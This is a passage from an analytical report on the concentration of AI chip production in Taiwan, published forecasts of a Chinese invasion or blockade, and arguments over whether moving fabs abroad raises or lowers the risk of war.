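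American policy, by contrast, aims to bring chip production to the United States. On 15 January 2026 the American and Taiwanese governments announced a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in chips, energy and AI in the United States. Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade Investment* (2026) notes that the governments released a fact sheet but not the full text. The USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, from February, adds that the investment would also cover electronics manufacturing for AI, which could move some server assembly to the United States. The memorandum only "contemplates" that companies will invest more, which is weaker than a commitment.

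The tariff terms concern Section 232 duties, which the United States imposes on national-security grounds. As Supply Chain Dive explains, a Taiwanese company building an American fab can import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of these duties during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity once the fab is finished. The company pays a reduced rate on imports above the quota.

A company building a US fab planned for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. If it then used its whole quota and ran the fab at full capacity, 40% of the wafers it supplied to the United States would be made there (20,000 of 50,000). The terms therefore reward companies for building in America while letting most of the supply keep coming from Taiwan. They also give companies less reason to finish a fab quickly, since the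 quota shrinks on completion.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, also has a 40% goal, but a much more demanding one. According to Jacobs, he wants to move about 40% of Taiwan's semiconductor manufacturing to the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January deal for TSMC's July pledge. Wei also thanked the government, but he said the reason for the fabs was demand from American customers. If he is right, a fall in AI spending would slow the move abroad even with the tariffs in place.

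### Where production will be in about 2030

The most useful projection comes from Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, as reported in Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026). It puts fabs outside Taiwan at about 20% of TSMC's total capacity by 2028, and US fabs at about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below by 2030. The 30% figure is the better guide for AI because the 20% figure includes older processes. Both date from March 2026, before TSMC's latest pledge.

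That pledge probably won't raise the 2030 figure by much. TSMC was already building its third Arizona fab in January 2026 and expects output in 2028 at the earliest. At a similar pace, a fab that broke ground in December 2026 would start producing around 2029 or 2030 and take another year or more to reach full output.

Mickle cites SEMI, an industry association, which expects the United States to increase its capacity to make chips of all kinds by 50% by 2030. SEMI still expects the US share of world production to be only about 10%, much as it was in 2020, because other countries are adding capacity too.

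The same thing is happening inside TSMC. Besides its 13 new fabs in Taiwan, the company planned by October 2026 to open five or six abroad, which puts roughly 30% of the new fabs overseas. (Reports of the call differ on the total under way, with 周 giving nearly 20 projects and 张 nearly 25.) Fabs vary in size, so this is only an approximate measure of new capacity. But it allows a simple calculation, with an invented starting point in which Taiwan has 95 of TSMC's 100 units of advanced capacity:

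| | Taiwan | Abroad | Share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| After adding 100 units, 30% of them abroad | 165 | 35 | 17.5% |
| After adding another 200 units, 30% of them abroad | 305 | 95 | 24% |

Growth therefore raises the share of production abroad while also increasing production in Taiwan. The share abroad can never pass 30% as long as only 30% of new capacity goes there, and capacity in Taiwan more than triples. But the capacity abroad in the last row is nearly as large as the company's total capacity at the start, which would matter a great deal to anyone who needed a fixed amount of compute rather than a fixed share of the world's supply.

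Most of the near-term growth in capacity is in Taiwan. TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity, all of it in Taiwan, to more than double in 2027. It is also converting 5 nm equipment there to 3 nm and is adding another 3 nm fab in Tainan, due in the first half of 2028. Concentration in the newest processes is therefore unlikely to fall much before 2028.

Costs, electricity supply and rival chipmakers could change how much production stays in Taiwan. Chips cost over 25% more to make in America, according to industry executives Mickle interviewed, and TSMC expects its overseas fabs to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin in their later stages. With a gross margin near 66%, TSMC can afford that. Electricity may push more fabs abroad. The Tribune reports that Wei worried in January about whether Taiwan could supply enough power for TSMC's expansion, though the economics ministry said there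 was no need to worry. Success at Samsung or Intel would also raise the share made outside Taiwan, and the 30% projection doesn't include either company because it covers only TSMC.

### Thresholds for the two states

Forecasters can classify the world as dispersed if at least half of the capacity for every production stage lies outside the war zone, and as concentrated if any stage falls short. Half is the natural threshold because a concentrated world gets most of its AI chips from the exposed region. A forecaster who thinks a third of normal output would be enough to keep AI on schedule can lower the threshold, as long as every later estimate uses the same one.

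| Stage | Test for a war confined to Taiwan | Late 2026 | Sign that the test is close to being met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | Half come from fabs outside Taiwan | Not met | Most new AI designs go into production abroad |
| Advanced packaging | Half of capacity is outside Taiwan | Not met | Arizona wafers no longer go to Taiwan, and large packaging plants abroad are full |
| High-bandwidth memory | Half of output comes from outside Taiwan | Met | |
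| Lithography machines | Half of output comes from outside Taiwan | Met | |
| Server assembly | Plants outside Taiwan can build half of all AI servers, with parts from elsewhere | Unclear | Suppliers of boards, cooling and power parts have moved too |

By this rule, AI chip production is concentrated now and, on TSMC's projection, will probably still be concentrated in 2030. If the threshold were a third, wafer production would be a close call in 2030, and the result would depend on packaging. For a war that reaches South Korea and Japan, memory production is also concentrated, and the new 3 nm fab in Kumamoto no longer counts as outside the war zone.

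A shift in production away from Taiwan would be visible in advance. At Arizona's second fab, about a year separates the arrival of equipment from the planned start of production, so any fab meant to ease the concentration in 2030 needs its machines by 2029 at the latest. Wafer orders and packaging contracts outside Taiwan are better evidence of a shift than groundbreakings, and all of these are much better evidence than pledges.

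## How likely forecasters think a war over Taiwan is

AI chip production will probably stay concentrated until at least 2030, so a war in the next few years would hit the industry while it is most exposed. Estimates of the chance of war come from forecasting websites, betting markets and governments. Even estimates for roughly the same event differ by about a factor of two.

### The published forecasts

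The Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) had drawn 886 forecasters by November 2025. Metaculus forecasters are volunteers who post probabilities and earn points for accuracy. The question's deadlines fall on 1 January, so "2028" means by the end of 2027. Manifold runs a similar question as a market in which traders bet play money.

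In May 2026, Polymarket's traders put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of the year at about 7%, according to DNotícias' *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). They bet real money on "Yes" shares that pay $1 if the invasion happens, and the price of 7 cents implies that chance. Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?* lists 33,872 traders in that market. For an invasion by the end of 2027, TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026) gives a chance of 15.5%, from a market with much less money traded.

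The last column of the table spreads each chance evenly over the years to the deadline, using a formula explained below.

| Event | By the end of | Chance | Date of forecast | Participants | Source | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion | 2027 | 10% | Nov 2025 | 886 | casens | 5% |
| Full-scale invasion | 2029 | 30% | July 2025 | About 800 | Metaculus | 8% |
| Full-scale invasion | 2034 | 41% | July 2025 | About 800 | Metaculus | 5% |
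| Full-scale invasion | 2029 | 35% | April 2026 | About 1,000 | Manifold | 11% |
| Offensive to take any inhabited part of Taiwan | 2026 | 7% | May 2026 | About 34,000 | DNotícias | 11% |
| Offensive to take any inhabited part of Taiwan | 2027 | 15.5% | June 2026 | $916,064 traded | TradingPedia | 10% |
| Full-scale blockade | 2029 | 40% | Nov 2025 | 90 | Metaculus | 12% |
| Full-scale blockade | 2034 | 70% | Nov 2025 | 90 | Metaculus | 12% |
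| China controls at least half of Taiwan | 2029 | 13% | Nov 2025 | Not given | Metaculus | 3% |

*Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts made between 2013 and 2023. A significant proportion of experts thought China would probably use some kind of force within ten years, though not necessarily invade, while forecasters still rated the overall risk of war as low. Individual forecasters can disagree more than the forecasting websites do. A comment on Manifold quotes a group called Sentinel, whose forecasters put the chance of an attempted invasion by 2030 at 43% overall, with individual answers ranging from 20% to 70%.

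### What counts as a war

Metaculus defines a full-scale invasion as China sending at least 1,000 troops to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule. The Manifold market uses the same test. Polymarket's test is looser. According to Struct's copy of the rules, it includes an offensive to control any inhabited island that Taiwan governs, such as Kinmen, just off the Chinese city of Xiamen. If China seized Kinmen and stopped there, Polymarket would pay out, but Metaculus would record no invasion. AI chip production might continue as before, since the fabs are on the main island.

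Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 and a 30% chance of an invasion, though far fewer people answered the blockade question. The chance of at least one is 40% if every invasion comes with a blockade, and 70% if the two never occur together. A forecaster who uses only the invasion figure could therefore miss more than half of the relevant risk.

The question about controlling half of Taiwan provides a rough check on the invasion figure. In a separate question, Metaculus (2024) forecasters gave China a 56% chance of controlling at least half of the island before 2030 if it invades by then. The chance of an invasion can then be no higher than

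13% ÷ 56% = 23%,

and it would be lower still if China might win control without invading. The direct forecast was 30%. The readings come from different dates, so forecasters may simply have changed their minds in between.

None of these forecasts covers a quarantine, which would not meet any of the definitions of an invasion and probably would not count as a full-scale blockade. A question based on deaths would give a different number. With a threshold of 1,000 killed, it would include a missile campaign without a landing but not a bloodless blockade, even if the blockade did more harm to the chip supply.

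### The American intelligence assessment

In its March 2026 annual threat review, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification (ODNI, 2026). It also reported that Chinese officials think an amphibious invasion would be extremely difficult and fairly likely to fail, especially if the United States intervened.

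The assessment gives no probability and covers only China's plans as of March. China's leaders could still make new plans in a crisis, and the statement about 2027 doesn't cover a blockade. Army Times (2026) notes that the Pentagon had said only months earlier that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. The two statements are compatible, because a government can prepare for a war it has no plan to start. Volný's *Washington už nevěří na invazi na Tchaj-wan v roce 2027* (2026) points out that William Burns, the former CIA director often cited for the 2027 date, was also describing military readiness.

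In October 2026, Reuters cited four people familiar with American thinking who said that officials now saw an invasion before 2028 as increasingly unlikely (The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, 2026). One reason was a purge of China's military, which had left two active members on its seven-member top command. The other was that Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. The sources thought China might increasingly consider using force if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions a separate identity for Taiwan, won a fourth term in a row.

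Three weeks later, *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) argued that many observers overstate the danger. Officials in Taiwan are more worried. After the March assessment, one told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the threat had not ceased. In June the defence ministry warned that it would have less notice of an attack, according to Volný.

Every figure in the table predates the October report. That report is a good reason to lower the forecasts for 2027, but a weaker reason to lower those for 2030, because the officials were partly moving their estimate of the danger to later years.

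### From a deadline to a yearly rate

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as hazard rates, where the hazard rate is the chance that war starts in a given year if it has not started before. If the rate h is the same every year, the chance of getting through n years without a war is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p is the forecast, gives

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

The Polymarket price of 15.5% on 16 June 2026 had 1.54 years to run, so

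h = 1 − 0.845^(1/1.54) = 10.4%.

Dividing 15.5% by 1.54 gives 10.1%, which is close enough, but over long periods this method understates the annual rate. For the 70% chance of a blockade by the end of 2034, it gives less than 8% a year, when the correct figure is about 12%. All the rates in the table are higher than the 2.5% a year that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 forecast implied for a severe war.

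The formula also helps to separate a change of opinion from the passing of time. Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026) gives Polymarket's price for an invasion in 2026 as 13% in early January, and by May it had fallen to 7%. At a constant hazard rate, four months without a war would have lowered it to about 9% anyway. On Metaculus, by contrast, the forecast for the end of 2027 fell from 20% in July 2025 to 15% in about September and 10% in November. Time alone would have lowered it only to about 17%, so forecasters had become less worried.

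A constant rate can still describe the risk poorly. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasts put the chance of an invasion at 5% by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2029 and 41% by the end of 2034. These forecasts imply a rate for each period. For 2028–2029, there is an 80% chance of reaching the start of the period without an invasion and a 10% chance of one during it, so the chance of an invasion in those two years, if none has happened earlier, is 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%.

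| Period | Chance of invasion, if none before | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 5% | 10% |
| 2026–2027 | 16% | 8% |
| 2028–2029 | 12.5% | 6% |
| 2030–2034 | 16% | 3% |

A falling rate makes sense for a forecaster who doesn't know how determined Beijing is, because each year without an attack is some evidence of restraint. The officials in the Reuters report instead expected little risk before 2028 and possibly much more afterwards. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, also expects China's new commanders to need a few years before an attack becomes realistic.

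Suppose the risk of war is 1% a year in 2026 and 2027 and 15% a year in 2028 and 2029. The total risk over the four years is 29%, similar to the Metaculus forecast. Spreading it evenly gives about 8% a year and a 16% chance of war by the end of 2027, but the true figure in this example is 2%. The timing matters a good deal for AI, because TSMC would probably have started making 3 nm chips in Arizona before a war in 2029 but might not have done so before a war in 2027.

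### How far to trust the numbers

Few of these forecasts have reached their deadlines. The Metaculus deadline of 1 January 2025 passed without an invasion, and Metaculus gave the community's forecasts a baseline score of 90.6. On that scale, a 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A constant forecast of 6% would have scored about the same as the community's forecasts, and a constant forecast of 1% would have scored nearly 99.

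This doesn't show that 1% was the better forecast, because wars are rare enough that a period without one is the most likely outcome under almost any estimate. The chance of five years without a war is 59% if the yearly risk is 10% and 90% if it is 2%, so five such years favour the lower estimate by only about 1.5 to 1.

Official warnings are even harder to score. In March 2021 Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the region, said that the threat to Taiwan was manifest "in the next six years", as quoted in Improve the News' *Will China invade Taiwan*. Fox News reports that this period became known in Washington as the "Davidson window". It closes in March 2027, but he was warning of a threat and gave no probability, so he won't be proved wrong if no war has started by then.

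The betting markets have problems too. Value The Markets' *U.S. Missile Usage in Iran Raises Odds for China Invading Taiwan* reported that $9,148 would move the price of Polymarket's small contract for an invasion by 30 June 2026 by five percentage points. The price was 2.6 cents at the time. The contract for the end of 2026 is far larger, but a single trader held 790,122 "Yes" shares in January, according to Asianet Newsable.

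Long contracts also tend to overstate small risks, because betting on "No" ties up money until the deadline. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere and the contract pays no interest, a true chance of 10% by the end of 2027 would produce a price of about 15%. That could account for most of the gap between Polymarket and Metaculus. Manifold uses play money, and a comment there from a team of three AI agents suggests that traders may be confusing a major crisis with a full-scale invasion. One blogger also thought Manifold's 22% for the end of 2027 was a bit high and bet against it (*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*).

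The Metaculus invasion forecasts deserve the most weight because they use a strict definition and draw on a fairly large number of forecasters. A reasonable estimate for the chance of an invasion is 5% a year, averaged over the next decade. Anything from 2% to 10% is defensible, with the years before 2028 towards the bottom of that range. A blockade is perhaps twice as likely, but that estimate comes from only 90 people.

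### An average over concentrated and dispersed futures

None of the questions in the table specifies where chips are made. A forecaster who answers one has to consider every way the chip industry might develop, at least implicitly, so the answer is already an average:

P(war) = P(concentrated) × P(war given concentrated) + P(dispersed) × P(war given dispersed).

Metaculus has a pair of questions that split the risk of an invasion of Taiwan by whether China disavows force. In June 2026, the 19 forecasters on these questions gave a 10% chance of an invasion if China disavows force and 41% if it doesn't. If there is a 20% chance that China disavows force, the overall chance of an invasion is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 41%, or about 35%. Someone who saw only the 35% could not work out the two conditional forecasts.

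The deadline affects how much a published forecast can differ from the chance of war if chip production stays concentrated. One forecast gives a 30% chance of an invasion by the end of 2029. Suppose production has a 95% chance of staying concentrated until then. If an invasion were impossible once production dispersed, the chance of an invasion with concentrated production would be 30 ÷ 95, or 32%. If an invasion were certain once production dispersed, that chance would be 25 ÷ 95, or 26%. The published 30% is therefore a good estimate of the chance of an invasion if production stays concentrated.

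The forecast for the end of 2034 is 41%, and the chance that production is still concentrated then might be 60%. With those figures, the same calculation puts the probability of war between 2% and 68% if production is still concentrated, and anywhere from 0% to 100% if it has dispersed.

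## Whether concentration makes war more or less likely

Published forecasts of war can't show whether concentration itself raises or lowers the risk. A forecaster has to judge that from arguments about what governments would do, and those arguments conflict.

China's leaders would start a war in a given year if they expected to do better by attacking then than by waiting. The location of the fabs could change how much a war would harm China, how likely the United States is to fight, what China would gain by stopping production, and what it would lose by waiting a few more years.

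### China's own need for the chips

The journalist Craig Addison has used "silicon shield" for two different theories. In 2000 he argued that the United States would defend Taiwan to protect its supply of electronics. By 2009 much of Taiwan's electronics production had moved to mainland China. Addison explains on SemiWiki that his documentary of that year therefore argued instead that China would hold back because an attack would hurt China itself. A 2009 review in the Taipei Times quotes Andy Grove of Intel calling this "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction".

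Under the 2009 theory, a war would stop the fabs even if China won quickly. Chinese companies would lose the chips they buy from Taiwan, and a world slump would cut demand for China's exports. Mark Liu, then the chairman of TSMC, similarly warned in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil on both sides (Taipei Times, 2022).

Fabs abroad would weaken only part of this shield, mainly by softening the global slump that a war would cause. A fab in Arizona doesn't make China less dependent on Taiwan, and if the United States stopped selling to China after an invasion, China would lose the Arizona chips too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war would cost China 4% of its output through missing chips and 6% through the slump. If dispersal halved the slump, the total cost would fall from 10% to 7%. The 4% from missing chips would disappear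 only if Chinese fabs could replace Taiwan's.

The theory also assumes that China could not seize the fabs and run them. To ensure this, McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, perhaps through an automatic mechanism, while the United States planned to evacuate the engineers. China made only about 6% of the chips it used in 2020, so losing TSMC's chips would stop its high-tech industries in the middle of a war. Their precedent was Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany.

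The proposal to destroy Taiwan's chip fabs found little support in Taipei or Washington. Taiwan's defence minister said that the island would not let the United States "blow up TSMC", and the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy warned that it would cost the world economy two trillion dollars within a year. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying the fabs would help China because Taiwan needs advanced chips for its own missiles, and recommends a chip embargo instead. China's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page rebuttal on its website.

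Other critics thought the threat unnecessary. In *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, McCallion (2022) argues that China could not keep captured fabs running because fighting might damage them, many engineers would leave, and the United States and its allies would cut off the machines and materials that no Chinese firm can replace. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) replies that such reassurance is almost an invitation to take TSMC, because Chinese engineers would probably find good enough substitutes eventually. He prefers the remote shut-off that ASML reportedly has for its lithography machines, but even that might fail if China first cut the fifteen undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet.

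Some people in China do think of TSMC as a prize. In June 2022 the economist Chen Wenling called for China to seize the company, although McCallion notes that she was discussing what to do if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. A popular columnist, Chen Feng, described Taiwan's chip industry as a potential springboard for China's economy. Neither sets policy, and McKinney concedes that the examples aren't decisive. If the fabs do attract an invader, moving some of them abroad would reduce the risk of war, but likely only slightly, because the fabs would probably be worth little for years after an invasion.

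### Whether the United States would fight

Addison (2000), in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, wrote that American dependence on Taiwan's factories made it "highly probable" that the United States would go to war for the island. He compared Taiwan to Kuwait, whose oil he thought was the main reason for the Gulf War of 1991. He also pointed to 1996, when China fired missiles into the Taiwan Strait and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. In this version, the American need for Taiwan's chips protects the island, so fabs in Arizona would directly weaken this protection. Pham and Scholten (2026) make that prediction in *The Chain of Peace*, arguing that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it could get through a war over the island with its own chip supply.

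The argument still has supporters in Taipei and Washington. *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race* (Lin, 2026) presents Taiwan as an irreplaceable partner for American AI. *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that David Feith, a former White House official, made a similar case at a forum in Taipei, where he said the United States and Taiwan must strengthen deterrence together to protect the technology they depend on. Japan's reasons for fighting are broader than protecting that technology. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Under a 2015 law, such a threat would allow her to send in the armed forces, according to The Straits Times.

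Kuwait is an imperfect comparison, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the oil was still in the ground after the war. An American defence of Taiwan could destroy the fabs it was meant to save. Goldstein argues that protecting TSMC's factories can't justify American intervention, and McCallion argues that a war with China would harm the United States far more than any chip shortage. Both are writing about what the United States should do, and it may act differently. Even so, the more American officials agree with them, the less reason Beijing has to expect the United States to go to war over chips.

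TSMC's fabs in America could also tie the United States and Taiwan more closely together. Goldstein fears that the investment will act as "a large bribe" by giving Americans a bigger economic interest in protecting Taiwan. RealClearPolicy's *Revive Taiwan's 'Silicon Shield'* (2022) presents the same possibility as a benefit and recommends bringing TSMC's research to the United States to strengthen deterrence. Both may be right about the effect as long as the Arizona fabs need Taiwanese engineers and packaging. If the fabs could run without Taiwan, the investment would give the United States much less reason to fight.

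Relying on the silicon shield could also make Taiwan complacent. McCallion thinks that Taipei's belief in the shield probably contributed to its low defence spending, and in 2026 Feith was still worried about underinvestment in the weapons best suited to resisting an invasion. A weaker defence would make an invasion easier, offsetting some of the protection the chips provide.

The effect of the American commitment also depends on the war event. A stronger commitment makes China less likely to invade but makes any invasion more likely to become a war between China and the United States. These invented numbers show how the two effects can combine:

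| | Chance that China invades | Chance that the US fights if it does | Chance of a US-China war over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated world | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Dispersed world | 25% | 40% | 10% |

In this example, dispersal makes an invasion more likely and a great-power war less likely. A forecaster who asks only about "war" could therefore conclude that dispersal either raises or lowers the risk.

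### The fabs as a target

China might attack Taiwan to cut off chips that the United States needs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) make this argument most fully in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. American AI companies have a narrow lead, which depends on chips from Taiwan that China can't freely buy. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was close to a decisive advantage in AI, a war could both bring Taiwan under Beijing's control and stop the supply of chips to its rival. By this reasoning, dispersing chip production lowers the risk of war, because stopping Taiwan's fabs achieves less once the United States has others.

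New AI fabs in Arizona wouldn't remove the whole incentive. Stratechery's *Chips and China*, written three weeks after the US export controls of October 2022, points out that Taiwan also leads in the older chips used in cars and appliances. China was building many fabs for these chips, while the United States made only 6% to 9% of them in 2019. Losing TSMC would therefore leave the United States short of basic chips that China could increasingly make for itself.

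There is little public evidence that China's leaders think this way. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves say that politics will remain the main consideration, and that Beijing may think the talk of human-level AI is overblown. A war would also leave intact the data centres that American companies have already built. Pham and Scholten cite estimates that the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15%. To catch up by stopping new production, China would have to keep the fabs closed for a long time while suffering the losses of a war.

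China may also be catching up without a war. The Council on Foreign Relations reports in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) that Chinese AI companies appear to have narrowed the gap since May, and that most people measure the American lead in months. A country that is gaining on its rival has less reason to risk a war. That would change if American AI progress suddenly accelerated and Chinese leaders thought they were about to fall permanently behind.

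If Beijing did want to cut off the supply of chips, it could blockade Taiwan, sabotage the fabs or fire missiles at them without landing troops. The argument therefore applies better to forecasts of a blockade or missile campaign than to forecasts of a full-scale invasion.

### How export controls change the incentives

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the advanced chips and chipmaking tools that China can buy. Stratechery asked in 2022, "if those chips are cut off, then what use is TSMC to China?" McKinney argues that these controls weaken the silicon shield, because a war can't deprive China of chips it already can't buy. Suppose Chinese companies would buy 100 units of Taiwanese chips without controls, and the controls block 60. A war would then deprive them of only the other 40.

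McKinney adds that China might become more dangerous whether or not it manages to replace the chips. If it succeeds, it has less to lose from a war. If it fails, capturing TSMC might look like the only way to keep up. The second half of this argument is weaker, since China would probably struggle to run the fabs it captured.

The controls are also far from complete. According to Pham and Scholten, the Trump administration lifted its restrictions on chip design software in July 2025 and began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 processor case by case in January 2026. It later cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies. Each step again gives China something to lose in a war. But Chinese regulators may undo this effect. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that they are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at foreign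 foundries, including TSMC.

Export controls change how the concentration of fabs in Taiwan affects the risk of war. Without controls, concentration exposes both China and the United States to a loss of AI chips. With strict controls, most of the loss falls on the United States and its allies. The argument that concentration deters China was therefore stronger before 2022 than it is now, and the argument that it makes the fabs a target was weaker.

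Pham and Scholten think that the network of suppliers behind TSMC is the main deterrent to China, and that focusing on the location of the fabs is a mistake. The network includes ASML's machines, German optics, Japanese chemicals and American software. They call it the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. Conquering Taiwan would not give China any of these suppliers. Pham and Scholten don't object to a TSMC fab in Arizona, because it leaves the network in place, but they oppose rebuilding the entire supply chain in the United States and imposing broad export controls that push China to build its own. They cite estimates that China won't have a working extreme-ultraviolet machine before 2030.

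### Why the move itself could be dangerous

Even if spreading out chip production would eventually make war less likely, the transition might make it more likely. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe American reliance on Taiwan as possibly "a shrinking window of opportunity" for China. An attack would do the most harm to American AI before the overseas fabs and packaging plants can work independently, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect before 2030. If that harm matters to Beijing, it has a reason to attack before then.

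James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war is costly, there should usually be a peaceful deal that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that neither can trust the other to keep to it later, which political scientists call a commitment problem. A state whose position is getting worse may fight now because it expects its rival to demand more once the rival is stronger. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the shift in power has to be large and fast to cause war in this way. If it is slow, the declining state loses little by waiting, and the cost of war is enough to keep the peace.

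Chip production is moving out of Taiwan slowly. TSMC will probably still make most of its newest chips there in 2030, so China would lose only a little of its leverage each year. China also has a reason to wait, because its armed forces are improving. McKinney and Harris expect the harm China would suffer from attacking Taiwan to keep falling as its military modernises.

Suppose that China would lose 100 units from a war in 2027 and 80 from one in 2032, and that it would value the harm to American AI at 40 units in 2027 and 15 in 2032. Waiting would reduce its losses by 20 units but reduce the value of that harm by 25, so attacking early is better by only 5 units. Attacking early also makes sense only if China values control of Taiwan at more than 60 units. With these invented numbers, the chips could tip a close decision toward war but couldn't cause a war by themselves.

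Other pressures on China to act soon might matter more than the relocation of chip production. McCallion worries that an American military build-up could persuade Beijing to use force before its prospects get worse. That could happen wherever the fabs were, so it would be a mistake to blame the resulting war on moving chip production.

If the transition effect is real, the deadline of the forecast matters. Compare a constant 5% yearly risk of war with a path on which the risk is 7% for four years while production moves, then 4% for six years once it has moved:

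| | War within 4 years | War within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% | 19% | 40% |
| 7% during the move, 4% afterwards | 25% | 41% |

The two paths carry almost the same risk of war over ten years, but a forecast to 2030 would show a clear increase. That increase would come while AI chip production was still concentrated. A forecaster who simply compared concentrated years with dispersed ones would therefore see more wars in the concentrated years, even though the attempt to disperse production had caused the difference.

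### Sovereignty and domestic politics

Many specialists think chips have little to do with the risk of war. The Chinese government wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations holds that this aim doesn't depend on any economic benefit. Xi has tied his legacy to unification, and in May 2026 he told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries. The Council adds that if China wanted the island for its fabs, it would make little sense for Chinese regulators to plan an AI industry that doesn't use them. McCallion expects Beijing to accept enormous economic costs if it thinks it might otherwise lose Taiwan for good.

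McKinney accepts that China's motive is political but argues that anything that changes the costs of invading Taiwan could still affect whether and when it attacks. China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years and hasn't invaded, which he attributes to the costs outweighing the benefits. McKinney and Harris note that Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he wouldn't want Taiwan back at that moment because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. Mao was willing to wait without giving up the claim.

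McKinney is right about the logic, but it doesn't follow that losing access to chips is a large part of what China would risk by invading. It would already risk military defeat, nuclear escalation, sanctions and the loss of seaborne trade. In October 2026, American officials gave two reasons for doubting that China would invade before 2028. Neither had to do with fabs, although the officials may have had other reasons. If politics and military readiness determine whether China invades, dispersing chip production has almost no effect on the chance of war.

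### What research on trade and war can add

Scholars have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. The traditional liberal view is that countries that trade heavily have more to lose by fighting. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* summarizes the opposing argument of Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin that dependence makes countries vulnerable and vulnerability leads to conflict. It accepts that governments can exploit such dependence, as Russia did with gas and China with rare earths.

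Under Dale Copeland's trade-expectations theory, as Pham and Scholten summarise it, dependence on trade promotes peace only if leaders expect to keep their access to markets and resources. A highly dependent state that expects to lose that access may go to war to secure it. The usual example is Japan in 1941, which depended on imported oil, faced an American embargo and seized the oilfields of Southeast Asia.

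In Copeland's theory, export controls matter more to the risk of war over Taiwan than the location of fabs does. The danger is greatest when China still badly needs foreign chips and expects to be refused them. As China learns to make its own, it has less need to fight for access but also less to lose from a war. The theory explains only the reduced need to fight. The comparison with Japan is also loose, because a captured oilfield can keep producing with fairly ordinary equipment, while a captured fab needs a constant supply of foreign parts.

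Statistical studies usually compare pairs of countries year by year to test whether those that trade more have fewer armed disputes. The results depend on the period and on how researchers measure trade. *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (John Oneal and Bruce Russett, 1997) found that trade reduced disputes between 1950 and 1985. *Economic Interdependence: A Path to Peace or a Source of Interstate Conflict?* (Katherine Barbieri, 1996) found that it increased them between 1870 and 1938.

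*Make Trade Not War?* (2008), by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, bears more directly on the effects of dispersing chip production. Using conflicts from 1950 to 2000, they found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded heavily with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded heavily with everyone else. They argue that a country with many other trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. By analogy, China would have less reason to avoid a war with Taiwan if it could get its chips elsewhere. American access to fabs in Arizona wouldn't give China another source of chips.

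The risk of war may depend on what countries trade as well as how much. Pham and Scholten's *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* examines whether international crises escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which codes each case for a set of conditions and looks for combinations that go with an outcome. Pham and Scholten conclude that complex supply chains deter conflict better than ordinary trade, because a conqueror can't capture the inputs that come from other countries. Their method identifies patterns but doesn't estimate how much a supply chain lowers the chance of war.

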